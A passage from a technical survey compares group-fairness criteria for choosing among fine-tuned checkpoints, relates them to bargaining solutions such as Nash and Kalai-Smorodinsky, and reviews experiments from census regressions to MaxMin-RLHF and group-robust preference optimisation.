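| C4 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.600 | **0.58** | 0.04 | −0.08 | −11% | −40% | 0.28 |
| C5 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.560 | 0.56 | **0** | −0.14 | −20% | −70% | 0.34 |

The seven measures select five different checkpoints. Group A scores below its reference of 0.70 at both C4 and C5, so a no-harm condition would rule them out. C5 is also worse than C4 for both groups, by 6 points for A and 2 for B, so its only advantage over C4 is equality.

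The balanced goal can select any of the five, depending on the allowed gap $\varepsilon$. It selects C5 when no gap is allowed, C4 when the limit is 10 or 20 points, C3 at 30, C2 at 40 and C1 at 47.

Small changes in a measure can also change which option ranks first. If the developer compares the smaller of the two groups' percentage improvements, C1 ranks first when counting right answers, but C3 ranks first when counting wrong ones, because C1 cuts B's error rate by only 19% while C3 cuts A's by 33% and B's by 29%. Similarly, C3 has the highest product of the two groups' scores, but C1 has the highest product of their gains (0.0260, against 0.0256 for C2).

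The underlying disagreement is about how many points for A a point for B is worth. From C1 to C2, A loses 4 points and B gains 3. From C2 to C3, A loses 6 and B gains 4, and from C3 to C4, A loses 18 and B gains 8. A developer who values a point for B at 1.4 points for A should therefore release C2, and one who values it at 2 should release C3. C4 makes sense only at values above 2.25, and no value justifies C5.

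### When the goals agree

The max-min rules agree when the groups start level and have the same room to improve. Suppose every group has reference score $c$ and headroom $h$, and let $m$ be a policy's lowest group score. Then

$$\text{smallest gain}=m-c,\qquad \text{smallest share}=\frac{m-c}{h},\qquad \text{largest regret}=c+h-m$$

A higher $m$ improves all three, so the rules rank any two policies alike. Some of the rules still agree when only half of the condition holds. If only the reference scores are equal, the lowest score and the smallest absolute gain rank policies alike. If only the headroom is equal, the gain, share and regret rules rank policies alike, because a group's regret is its headroom minus its gain.

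When groups have equal reference scores and equal headroom, the max-min rules all agree, but the average can still rank policies differently. The max-min rules rank a policy that scores 0.60 on both groups above one that scores 0.95 on one group and 0.59 on the other, while the average ranks the second policy higher.

The goals no longer conflict when the prompt reveals the group and the model has enough capacity. Each group can then reach its own best score, so in the example a single policy could score 0.90 on A and 0.70 on B. The average, the share of headroom, the regret rule and both products all select this policy. Under max-min, it ties with a policy that scores 0.75 on A and 0.70 on B, because B can't exceed 0.70. The smallest-gain rule has a similar tie, because A can gain at most 20 points, so gains for B above 20 points don't raise the minimum. The lexicographic rule breaks both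 ties in favour of the policy that gives each group its best score.

Exact equality still requires a sacrifice here. Equal scores would bring A down from 0.90 to 0.70, and equal absolute gains would hold B at 0.50. Equal shares and equal regrets cost nothing, because each group has all of its headroom and no regret. (Han and colleagues write that this isn't a point of equal regret, but every group's regret there is zero.)

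So conflict must come from shared prompts, shared capacity or limited data. In the 70/30 example, two groups sent the same prompt and preferred different answers. *Group Robust Preference Optimization*, by Ramesh and colleagues, allows for this case and for groups defined by topic, such as maths and chemistry. Prompts on different topics rarely overlap, and the prompt itself usually reveals the group.

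*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) shows how capacity matters in a linear network where several tasks share one hidden layer and each task has its own output layer. If the hidden layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, every task can reach its lowest possible loss at once. There is then only one Pareto-optimal outcome, and any set of positive task weights leads to it. With fewer units than tasks, the tasks compete. The paper adds that a wide enough non-linear network also has a single best outcome.

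That result concerns training loss. As with Group DRO, a large model can fit its training data but do badly on new prompts, so giving B's examples more weight could still help B and make A's results worse. A fixed annotation budget creates a conflict before training begins, since each comparison collected from A leaves one fewer to collect from B.

A developer can partly test for the cause by adding the group's name to the prompt and training again. If A and B can now both improve, their conflict came from the prompts they share. If not, the developer can next try a larger model or more data for B. Choosing among C1 to C5 makes sense only when the developer can't get a better set of checkpoints.

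### Groups as bargainers

Bargaining theory, which began with John Nash's work in 1950, studies how parties should share the benefits of an agreement. Han and colleagues translate group fairness into its terms. The groups are the players, and a group's performance is its payoff. The reference is the disagreement point, meaning what each player gets if talks fail. Each group's own best score is its ideal, and the available policies are the possible agreements. The criteria then match solutions that economists have studied for decades:

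| Criterion | Classical solution | Axioms it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | Utilitarian | No harm, scale invariance, both kinds of monotonicity |
| Highest lowest score | Rawlsian | No harm, scale invariance |
| Highest smallest absolute gain | Egalitarian | Scale invariance |
| Lowest largest regret | Equal-loss | No harm, scale invariance, independence, strong monotonicity |
| Highest product of gains | Nash | Both kinds of monotonicity |
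| Highest smallest share of headroom | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Independence, strong monotonicity |

An axiom here is a property that a good rule should arguably have:

- **Pareto optimality:** the rule never passes up a Pareto improvement.
- **Symmetry:** groups in interchangeable positions get equal results.
- **No harm:** the no-harm condition, which bargaining theory calls individual rationality.
- **Scale invariance:** changing the unit or the zero point of one group's scores doesn't change the chosen policy.
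- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** removing policies that the rule didn't choose doesn't change its choice.
- **Individual monotonicity:** new policies don't make a group worse off if they leave every other group's best score unchanged.
- **Strong monotonicity:** new policies never make any group worse off.

The table assumes two groups, policies that the developer can mix freely, and a Pareto-optimal policy that equalises whatever the max-min rule measures. All six rules satisfy symmetry and, under these assumptions, are Pareto optimal. Without these assumptions, the lowest-score, smallest-gain and regret rules can select a policy even when another would improve one group's performance without harming any other group. Minimising the gap has no row because it isn't a bargaining solution. It violates Pareto optimality outright, as C5 does.

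The analogy with bargaining is weak in one respect. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that any player in bargaining can bring about the disagreement point by refusing to agree, but speakers of a dialect can't veto a release and go back to the old model. A developer therefore can't justify protecting the reference policy by appealing to consent and needs another reason, such as existing users' reliance on it. Kıbrıs also distinguishes using a bargaining rule to predict what negotiators will do from using it to advise an arbitrator, and only the second use fits fine-tuning.

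Each of these rules depends only on payoffs, so it gives the same answer in any two situations with the same available scores and the same reference. Critics of the theory have attacked this. B's low reference score might come from hard questions or from years of neglected data collection, and each rule in the table gives the same answer either way.

The share rule's choice also depends heavily on the disagreement point, as *The Kalai-Smorodinski solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization* (2019) warns. Suppose the test has four options per question and the developer measures shares from random guessing, 0.25 for both groups, instead of from the current model. C3 then gives B 56% of its headroom, while C4 gives A 57% and B 73%. The rule therefore switches from C3 to C4, even though C4 is 8 points worse for A than the current model.

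### What the axioms mean for the checkpoints

The share rule violates independence because each group's headroom depends on the best score available for that group. If the model trained for B alone didn't exist, the best available score for B would be C4's 0.58, and B's headroom would shrink from 0.40 to 0.28. C2 would then give B 57% of its headroom and A 80%, so the rule would select C2 instead of C3. Including the B-only model therefore lowers A's score from 0.86 to 0.80, even though nobody planned to release that model.

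That model is arguably relevant, because it shows how much B gives up by sharing a model with A. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) bases its solution on the view that the best outcome each party could get should count. If it does count, an error in estimating headroom can change which checkpoint users get.

The regret rule is more exposed to this. Suppose researchers train a B-only model that scores 0.90, while the five checkpoints stay the same. C3's largest regret rises to 0.40 and C4's to only 0.32, so the rule now selects C4. Switching to C4 lowers A's score from 0.80 to 0.62, below its reference, although only B's best achievable score has changed. The share rule would still select C3. Herrero Blanco and Marco Gil (1992) noted in *A note on the equal-loss principle for bargaining problems* that the equal-loss solution doesn't in general guarantee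 players their disagreement payoff.

Nash's rule breaks monotonicity. Suppose C1 weren't available, and the model trained for A alone scored 0.90 on A and 0.30 on B. Maximizing the product of gains would then select C2, where B scores 0.46. Adding C1 leaves both groups' best scores unchanged, but the rule now selects C1, and B's score falls to 0.43. If the developer could also mix checkpoints at random, B's score would still fall, to 0.44.

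Two entries in the table differ from Han and colleagues' comparison, which lists the smallest-gain rule as breaking independence and the regret rule as breaking individual monotonicity. A policy's smallest gain doesn't depend on which other policies are available, so removing rejected policies can't change which policy has the largest smallest gain. For regret, suppose both groups start with the same regret $\ell$, and new policies raise A's best score by $\delta$ and leave B's unchanged. The old policy is still available, and its largest regret is now $\ell+\delta$. Any policy that made A worse off would give A a regret above $\ell+\delta$, so the rule would choose the old policy over it. *Axiomatizations of the equal-loss and weighted equal-loss bargaining solutions* (2017) uses a restricted form of monotonicity to characterise the two-player equal-loss solution.

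For two groups, Kalai and Smorodinsky proved that only their solution satisfies all four of Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and individual monotonicity. Kıbrıs gives a short proof. We rescale each group's scores so that the reference is 0 and the group's best is 1, and let $x$ be the Pareto-optimal point where the two rescaled scores are equal. We first consider a smaller set containing only $x$, the reference, the points $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and mixtures of these. This set is symmetric, so a symmetric and Pareto-optimal rule must select $x$. Adding back the remaining policies leaves both groups' best scores at 1, so by monotonicity neither group can do worse than at $x$. Since $x$ is Pareto-optimal, no policy is better for one group without being worse for the other, so the rule still selects $x$.

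This theorem supports the share rule to the extent that scale invariance is desirable. Scale invariance is hard to do without for learned rewards, which have no common unit. It matters less for accuracy, where the smallest-gain rule satisfies strong monotonicity instead of scale invariance. Han and colleagues suggest first choosing the axioms that matter in the application, and then the rule that satisfies them.

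### Roth's result for three or more groups

The theorem doesn't extend to three groups. *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games* (Roth, 1979) proves that with three or more players, no rule satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry and even a restricted form of monotonicity, which requires that new options harm no one if they leave every player's best possible payoff unchanged. The proof doesn't use scale invariance, so dropping that requirement doesn't avoid the impossibility.

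Roth's counterexample can be restated in shares of headroom. Suppose there are three groups and two policies besides the reference. Policy P gives the groups shares of 0, 1 and 1, policy Q gives them 1, 0 and 1, and the developer can mix the policies. Groups 1 and 2 compete, but group 3 gets its full headroom under either P or Q, so any Pareto-optimal rule gives it a share of 1.

Now a better training method allows every combination of shares in which no share exceeds 1 and the total doesn't exceed 2. P and Q are still among the options, and each group's highest possible share is still 1. But the groups are now in identical positions, so a symmetric and Pareto-optimal rule has to give each of them 2/3. Group 3's share falls from 1 to 2/3 because the developer's options improved.

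A rule could avoid this drop by giving group 3 only one half at the start, the same as groups 1 and 2 get from an even mixture of P and Q. Every group would then rise from one half to two thirds. But this is levelling down, because it withholds half of group 3's possible improvement without benefiting the others.

Requiring exactly equal shares, already a poor goal with three groups, would prevent any improvement over the reference here. Unless results for group 3 can be deliberately worsened, the only mixture of P, Q and the reference with equal shares is the reference itself. The max-min rule does better, giving groups 1 and 2 a share of one half each and group 3 a full share.

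*Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) showed that the lexicographic version is the only rule that satisfies a revised list of axioms. The revised monotonicity axiom protects a group from losing when new options are added, but only if those options leave the combinations available to the other groups unchanged. In Roth's example, the new options change those combinations by letting groups 1 and 2 both have a full share, at group 3's expense. So the weaker axiom permits group 3's loss.

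If a model serves 17 languages and its performance drops in one of them after a better training method becomes available, the developer may still have applied the rule correctly. By Roth's theorem, any symmetric rule that wastes nothing will sometimes cause such drops. Under the share rule the drop is limited, because the no-harm theorem guarantees that no language falls below the reference.

### Convexity and neural networks

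These theorems assume that the set of possible outcomes is convex, meaning that every weighted average of two possible outcomes is also possible. Han and colleagues show that a slightly weaker condition is enough, namely that mixing outcomes creates no new Pareto-optimal ones. They prove that this condition holds when the loss is convex in the model's parameters and the parameters range over a closed, bounded and convex set. A second version of the theorem requires a loss that is convex in the predictions and a set of models that contains the average of any two of its members.

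Neural networks generally meet neither condition. Two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order, and averaging their weights usually gives a network that computes a different function. Averaging their predictions works better, but a network that reproduces the average may have to be twice as wide, and it would then no longer be in the original set.

Training only the last layer restores convexity for some losses. Ramesh and colleagues use this to show that the GR-DPO game has an equilibrium, meaning a policy and a set of group weights where neither the developer nor the adversary can do better by changing only their own choice. The bargaining theorems could then apply to groups' DPO losses, but not to their accuracy, which isn't a convex function of the last layer's weights.

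Randomising can make the set convex without any assumption about the network. Kıbrıs gives the example of a couple who can't decide between the park and the cinema and toss a coin. A developer can do the same by sending each prompt to C1 or C3 with equal probability. Group performance is an expectation, so each group's score is exactly the average of its scores under the two models, which is 0.85 for A and 0.465 for B. The developer has to run both models, though, and should draw again for every prompt, because drawing once per user would permanently leave half of B's speakers with the worse model.

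Choosing between models at random can give every group a lower expected loss than a compromise model does. In the earlier example of three models with losses of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6), the third was the max-min choice, but no fixed group weights led to it. A coin toss between the first two gives each group an expected loss of 0.5, which is lower than the third model's 0.6. In general, if no fixed weights lead to a policy, some lottery over the other policies is better for every group. Hu and colleagues found such policies even in their linear network. With three tasks and one hidden unit, the possible outcomes form four curved surfaces, and a well-balanced Pareto-optimal outcome lies in a valley where three of them meet. They also propose randomisation as the remedy. Group DRO's changing weights are therefore most useful to a developer who can release only one model.

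Without lotteries, some of the axioms' guarantees fail. *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems* (Xu and Yoshihara, 2020) reviews which results still hold. The egalitarian and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions extend to non-convex sets as long as players can always accept less than they could have. Nash's rule can produce ties. For example, gains of (0.20, 0.10) and (0.10, 0.20) have the same product, so the rule treats the groups alike, but the developer must choose which group gets the larger gain.

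Xu and Yoshihara note that with a finite list of checkpoints, there may be no outcome with equal gains or equal shares. The max-min versions still select an outcome, but they no longer have the expected properties. If the developer has only C1 and C3, the smallest-gain rule selects C1, with A at 0.90. Adding C2 makes the rule switch to C2, and A falls to 0.86, which violates the strong monotonicity listed for this rule in the table. If the developer could mix C1 and C3, the rule would give each group a gain of about 15.9 points, and adding C2 would raise both gains to 16.

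The no-harm theorem and the conditions for agreement don't require convexity, so they apply to a set of five checkpoints as well as to a continuous range of policies.

Han and colleagues' guarantee about sample size relies on standard limits on the complexity of a model class. Those limits don't work for models with more parameters than their data can determine, and they leave this case as an open problem. A developer fine-tuning a large language model therefore has to measure the trade-off on held-out data from each group.

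## Controlled experiments with prediction models

With small models that predict a number or a label, researchers can compare the goals exactly. They can train a linear regression thousands of times with different group weights and trace the whole trade-off curve of Pareto-optimal outcomes. Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026) explain in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization: An Efficient Bilevel Framework* that this works when the group losses are convex and at least one is strictly convex, because some set of weights then gives a model as close as desired to any Pareto-optimal one. Researchers can also train on one group alone to find that group's best performance, and therefore its headroom. Few developers could afford to do either with a language model.

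### Headroom in census data

Han and colleagues ran such sweeps on the 2018 American Community Survey, a large census survey of US households. They predicted full-time workers' log income from one feature at a time: age, education, marital status, or whether the person was the household's main respondent. They divided the workers in each of the 50 states by sex or by race (white and non-white), and fitted the regression with 10,001 different group weights for each of the 400 combinations of state, division and feature. The reference model always predicted the average log income.

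The ratio of the two groups' headroom ranged from 0.04 to 3.48, with a median of 0.80. The groups had nearly equal headroom (a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25) in 27% of the combinations. One group had more than twice the other's headroom in 26%, made up of 91 of the 200 combinations divided by race and 13 of the 200 divided by sex. Some of this spread may be sampling error, because estimates of small headroom are unreliable. Han and colleagues give no error bars for the ratios and don't mention testing on held-out data.

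These differences matter most for the regret rule, which minimises the largest distance between any group and its own best. The paper gives both groups' shares of headroom under this rule for three cases:

| State, division and feature | Headroom ratio | Group with less headroom | Group with more headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Dakota, race, age | about 1 to 10 | −74% (white) | 82% (non-white) |
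| North Dakota, sex, education | about 1 to 3 | −28% (men) | 58% (women) |
| Hawaii, race, age | about 1 to 3.5 | 24% (non-white) | 78% (white) |

In the first case, the share rule gives both groups 57%. If white workers' headroom is 1 unit and non-white workers' is 10, the regret rule leaves white workers about 1.7 units from their best and non-white workers about 1.8. The rule treats these distances as equal, but 1.7 units is more than white workers' entire headroom, so the model predicts their incomes less accurately than the constant guess does.

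The share rule avoids this harm, but it leaves non-white workers 2.5 units worse off than the regret rule does, in the same units, and white workers 1.3 units better off. A developer who wants the largest total reduction in error, counting the groups equally, would prefer the regret rule here. The case for the share rule depends on the no-harm condition, or on the view that a group with little to gain has as strong a claim to its small gain as another group has to a large one.

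Han and colleagues chose their detailed examples from states with pronounced asymmetry, so the North Dakota case isn't typical. In 47% of the 400 combinations, the larger headroom was between 1.25 and 2 times the smaller. For example, if two groups had headroom of 2 and 3 units and each had a regret of 1.2, they would gain 40% and 60% of their headroom. Using all four features together also reduced the asymmetry. The headroom ratio for race rose from about 0.10 to 0.32 in North Dakota, and in California the ratios were 1.14 for race and 1.22 for sex. Han and colleagues don't report the average distance between the rules' solutions over the 400 combinations, which would be the best measure of how much the choice of rule usually matters.

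### Sampling methods and penalties

Ordinary training, balanced sampling and minimax training each pick one point on the curve. Suppose group A's loss is $\theta^2$, group B's is $4(1-\theta)^2$, and A supplies 90% of the data:

| Training method | $\theta$ | A's loss | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling (every example equally likely) | 0.31 | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Balanced sampling (both groups equally likely) | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
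| Minimax | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Balanced sampling overshoots in this example and makes A the worse-off group, because B's loss rises more steeply than A's.

Tanji and colleagues learn the group weights during training. An inner step trains the model with the current weights, and an outer step changes the weights to reduce whichever measure of unfairness the developer has chosen. They tested the method on real tabular data with seven such measures, and report that it did better on the chosen measure than uniform sampling, balanced sampling and minimax training, without lowering accuracy on test data. This is not very surprising, since none of the other three methods trains on the chosen measure. But it suggests that a developer who cares about a particular measure shouldn't expect balanced sampling or minimax training to optimise it.

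In the same paper, Tanji and colleagues test the common alternative of adding a penalty for unfairness to the loss. They trained a logistic regression on three samples of US employment data, with a penalty on one measure of unfairness, and varied the penalty's strength. The resulting models moved off the trade-off curve, meaning that other models would have had a lower loss for men, for women or for both without raising it for either. Critics of equality constraints predict this inefficiency. But a model off the curve may score better on the penalised measure than any model on it, and a method restricted to the curve can't find that model.

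### Excess loss in medical data

Both groups in the census data have the same features, but patients often have different ones because doctors order different tests for different people. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) defines a group as the patients who have had the same set of tests. However good the model, a patient who has only filled in a questionnaire may be harder to diagnose than one who has also had blood tests. Konti and colleagues therefore minimise the largest excess loss across groups, where a group's excess loss is the gap between its loss and the lowest loss it could reach.

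Their main way of estimating that lowest loss is nested cross-validation, which works as follows for each group:

1. Set aside a fifth of the group's training patients.
2. Use the other four fifths to choose among 14 candidate models, by repeatedly training on two thirds of these patients and testing on the remaining third.
3. Train the chosen model on the four fifths and measure its loss on the fifth set aside.
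4. Repeat for each of the other fifths, average the five losses, and subtract a margin for sampling error.

Choosing a model and scoring it on the same patients would make the estimate too low on average. The margin protects small groups, since an estimate that is too high would understate a group's excess loss and reduce its weight in training. Konti and colleagues prove that only differences between the groups' errors affect the solution. If every group's estimate is too high by 0.1, the solution stays the same.

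They tested the method on a US health survey of 17,005 adults, records of 920 heart patients from four hospitals, and 128,680 mammography records. The paper's main result is a worst-group loss up to 79% lower than that of a competing method, which trained on equal numbers of records from each group. The largest reduction, from 4.98 to 1.05, came in a version of the mammography data where no two groups shared an imaging view. The competing method was still slightly more accurate for its worst group (58.8% versus 58.0%). Models with similar accuracy can have very different losses because the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily.

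The 79% also isn't evidence for excess loss as a criterion, because the method changes the network too. Each group has its own encoder, a small network that converts its test results into a common format. A final network, shared by all groups, then makes the prediction. During training, "anchors" pull patients from all groups with the same outcome towards a common point. Konti and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part at a time. In the same version of the mammography data, training the network on raw worst-group loss without anchors gave a worst-group loss of 1.00, slightly better than the full method. Training it on average loss gave 3.22. Most of the gain over average-loss training therefore came from giving more weight to badly served groups, whether judged by raw or excess loss.

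The worst-group excess losses for the original groups separate the two changes (lower is better):

| Training objective | Health survey | Heart patients | Mammography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.328 | 0.230 | 2.587 |
| Worst raw loss | 0.275 | **0.197** | 0.177 |
| Worst excess loss | **0.264** | 0.276 | **0.165** |
| Worst excess loss, with anchors | 0.280 | 0.206 | 0.240 |

Changing the criterion from raw loss to excess loss helped slightly on two datasets and hurt on the third. The survey groups' estimated lowest losses were all between 0.242 and 0.279, so subtracting them hardly changed the groups' ranking. The estimates for the heart data varied more but were less reliable. One hospital had only 123 patients, and the margin for sampling error cut its estimate from 0.238 to 0.076, which made the hospital look much further from its lowest loss than it probably was. Training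 on excess loss led to a lower worst raw loss on the heart data (0.558 versus 0.589), so each criterion did better on the measure the other was meant to minimise. Konti and colleagues report no significance tests for these comparisons.

The full method had the lowest excess loss of all the ablation variants in only one of six settings, where it beat the next-best variant by only 0.006. In that setting, the survey's features were reassigned so that no two groups shared any and the groups' lowest losses differed more. When the heart data's features were divided in the same way, the full method had a higher excess loss than every competing method, including separate models for each hospital.

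The clearest evidence for excess loss comes from artificial data, for which the researchers could calculate each group's lowest possible loss. They chose the noise to make these lowest losses very different, so the largest group was almost impossible to predict and the smallest was easy. Training on raw loss favoured the largest group, which was already within 0.02 of its lowest loss, and left the smallest group 0.51 above its own. Training on excess loss without anchors reduced the worst group's distance to 0.39. In a version where the groups shared no tests, the worst distance fell from 0.27 to 0.12. But when the smallest group had only 30 examples and the largest had 20,000, the smallest group also had the highest raw loss, and the two criteria performed about equally well. Excess loss helps when it changes which group counts as worst and the estimates are good.

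### No-harm tests on image models

A benchmark by Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, asks whether methods for reducing bias can narrow gaps without making either group worse off. It compares 13 methods with ordinary training on seven image datasets, six of which divide people by gender, race, age or skin type. The seventh divides pictures of birds by their background. These are the test results for five of the methods:

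| Method | How it works | Narrower gap | Neither group worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | randomly alters training images | 2 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| FSCL | learns similar representations for the same class across groups | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Resampling | balances how often groups appear | 1 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Group DRO | gives more weight to high-loss groups | 5 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| GapReg | penalises differences between groups | 5 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

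(The gap is in accuracy, or in a related score called AUC for the two medical datasets.)

Tan and colleagues recommend RandAugment to improve both fairness and performance. It met the no-harm condition on all seven datasets, and the worse-off group's score rose on six and was essentially unchanged on the seventh. But it failed under the balanced goal on five datasets because the better-served group gained more. GapReg narrowed the gap on five datasets, but it made at least one group worse off on every dataset and both groups worse off on five. FSCL came closest to satisfying both goals, narrowing the gap without harming either group on four datasets.

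Group DRO is meant to raise the worse-off group's score, and the theory of max-min training suggests that it should, but it lowered that score on five of the seven datasets. Part of the reason may be memorisation of the training data, which Sagawa and colleagues found could undermine Group DRO in large networks.

These verdicts also depend on how well the researchers tuned ordinary training. For each dataset, Tan and colleagues trained many ordinary models and recorded the best score any of them reached for each group. They used the model whose scores came closest to that pair as the baseline. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise wavy hair in celebrity photographs, this baseline scored about 90.5% for one gender and 83.8% for the other. Group DRO scored about 89.8% and 83.5%, so it failed the no-harm test. The same Group DRO model would have passed against a poorly tuned baseline that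 scored two points lower for both groups.

Tan and colleagues found that the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the model), its learning rate and the choice of pretrained weights had the clearest effects on accuracy and disparities. Network depth and batch size mattered less. They argue that using one fixed configuration for every method and dataset can make a new method look better than it is. Few studies of larger models could tune their baselines this thoroughly, because the benchmark took more than 10,000 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors.

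A method can meet a fairness criterion on the data used to select it and fail on new data. DFR, which retrains only a network's last layer, met the no-harm condition on all seven datasets in validation but on only two in the final test. This is a good reason to keep a separate test set for each group.

Tan and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, on classifying the same kinds of images without further training. On one dataset, LLaVA-1.6 34B had a gap of 0.7 points, compared with 4.3 for the ordinary image model, but it scored about 10 points lower for the better-served group and 6 lower for the other. On another dataset, Gemma 3 27B scored higher than the ordinary image model for both groups and had a smaller gap. Larger models didn't consistently have smaller gaps. Averaged over five datasets, moving from the 11-billion-parameter Llama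 3.2 to the 90-billion version raised accuracy from 74.5% to 76.0% but widened the gap from 10.1 to 11.1 points.

### Differences from language-model fine-tuning

The cause of conflict may be different in a language model. In the North Dakota regression, one slope had to describe the relation between age and income for both groups. A language model that can tell the groups apart may learn both patterns, and it can transfer what it learns from one language to another. A developer therefore can't use the census results to estimate how much improving performance in one language would worsen it for speakers of another.

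Estimating each group's best performance would also take far more computation. The nested procedure with 14 candidates takes up to 215 fits per group (five rounds, each with 42 trial fits and one final fit). For 17 languages, that would be 3,655 fine-tuning runs. A developer would have to use far fewer, which could make the estimates unreliable. As the heart data show, an unreliable estimate can direct training towards the wrong group.

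The models in these experiments choose from fixed labels or predict a number, and the data contain the right answer. A language model writes its own response. If a reward model scores responses less accurately for one group, that group's measured performance can rise while the responses it receives get worse. In reinforcement learning, the model also trains on its own responses, so changing the group weights changes the later training data.

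The reference in these experiments also differs from the reference policy in fine-tuning. Han and colleagues compare their models with a constant guess, and Tan and colleagues compare theirs with a separately trained model. Neither experiment tests a KL penalty. Fine-tuning can also erase abilities the model already had.

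## Controlled experiments with fine-tuned language models

Researchers have fine-tuned language models for the worst-off group in two main settings: groups of people who want different answers, and groups of tasks that need different kinds of reasoning. Most of these experiments use small models, with 7 billion parameters or fewer. None of the experiments below trains the same model under all three goals, but we can often judge the published group scores by more than one goal.

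### Survey opinions from five countries

Ramesh and colleagues tested GR-IPO, the squared-loss variant of GR-DPO, by fine-tuning Google's Gemma-2B on GlobalOpinionQA. This dataset contains 2,554 multiple-choice survey questions and the percentage of people in each country who chose each answer. The groups were Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 examples each, and every prompt named the country. The researchers first trained the model to give each country's most popular answer, then trained it on comparisons in which that answer was preferred to a randomly chosen one.

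Averaged over five runs, GR-IPO did better than ordinary IPO for the worst-off country, in loss and in how often the model ranked the two answers correctly. The countries' losses also ended closer together. The worst-country scores test the max-min goal, and the spread of losses tests the balanced goal. Every country starts with the same IPO loss, so lowering the highest final loss also increases the smallest improvement in loss.

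GR-IPO shifted weight towards the two countries where the starting model was least accurate. These were Egypt and Japan, if the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them. Japan had the most data of the five, so weighting each country by the inverse of its size would have given Japanese examples the least weight. Ramesh and colleagues found the same weakness in inverse-size weighting with artificial data. When two groups differed in difficulty but not in size, it was identical to ordinary training, and the group-robust methods had a lower worst-group loss than both.

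The training comparisons leave out how divided each country is. An answer chosen by 51% of one country and 95% of another wins in both. Accuracy therefore measures how well the model learned each country's most popular opinion, and a model could score perfectly while ignoring everyone who holds a different one.

### Pooled rewards against max-min rewards

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested MaxMin-RLHF on GPT-2, a small early language model, which they trained to write film reviews. In the simulated comparisons, an 80% majority preferred positive reviews and a 20% minority preferred short ones. Training with one pooled reward model made the reviews positive but long, while MaxMin-RLHF made them both positive and short. The two preferences hardly conflict, so this experiment shows that pooling can neglect a minority even when serving it would hurt the majority little.

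The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 played the part of the annotators, in three pairs of groups with different preferences. For one pair, Chakraborty and colleagues varied how many annotators came from each group and measured how often a pooled reward model agreed with each:

| Majority to minority | Agreement with majority | Agreement with minority |
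|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

A two-to-one majority was enough to make the reward model slightly less accurate than random guessing for the minority. Increasing the ratio further did not improve its accuracy for the majority.

The researchers then fine-tuned Tulu2-7B and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the original model, according to each group's preferences. These are the win rates for the two groups in each pair:

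| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5%, 60.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% | 57.8%, 55.6% |
| Pooled, 1 to 1 | 56.0%, 52.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% |
| Pooled, 10 to 1 | 55.1%, 45.1% | 54.0%, 46.0% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

The training objective is max-min, but these win rates test the relative-improvement goal because they compare each trained model with the starting model, so 50% means no change. MaxMin-RLHF improved on the starting model for all six groups. Pooled training with a 10 to 1 majority left the minority's win rate below 50% in every pair, which violates the no-harm condition.

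However, the 10 to 1 models aren't a fair comparison for max-min training, because MaxMin-RLHF was trained on data from equal numbers of annotators in each group. The lower of its two win rates in each pair exceeded that of the pooled model with equal numbers by 5.5, 0.8 and 2.9 points. Each win rate was measured on 50 prompts, so its standard error is about 7 points. The experiment is therefore better evidence for balancing the data than for max-min training on data that are already balanced.

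### When the worst-off group has little data

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. They found that MaxMin-RLHF brought the minority's results close to the majority's only when the minority's share reached about 20%, which was its share in the original experiment.

MaxMin-RLHF fails below it because the method learns each group's reward model from that group's comparisons alone. The bound on a reward model's error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N_u}$, where $N_u$ is the number of comparisons from group $u$. If a 5% minority supplies 50 of 1,000 comparisons and the majority supplies the other 950, the minority's bound is about 4.4 times as large. Giving the minority more weight in the next stage doesn't correct this error, and trains the policy harder on a reward that may not match what the minority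 wants.

Mukherjee and colleagues therefore let the groups share most of the reward model. They describe each response by a list of $d$ features and write the group's reward parameters as

$$\theta_u = B\,w_u$$

Each of the $K$ columns of the matrix $B$ represents a trait that people might value, and all groups' comparisons help to estimate $B$. The vector $w_u$ holds the group's weights on those traits. With 1,000 features and 5 traits, a separate reward model has 1,000 numbers to learn from the minority's comparisons, while the shared version has only 5 that are specific to the minority. Zhong and colleagues' theory uses shared dimensions in the same way. Sharing traits offers no advantage if the groups have none in common, and the method then reduces to MaxMin-RLHF.

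The experiments compared the shared model with MaxMin-RLHF on film reviews, mathematical reasoning and single-turn dialogue, using the minority's average score and win rate. Both metrics measure progress towards the max-min goal when the minority is the worst-off group. The shared model did better on all three tasks, especially with small minorities, and raised the win rate by up to 20%.

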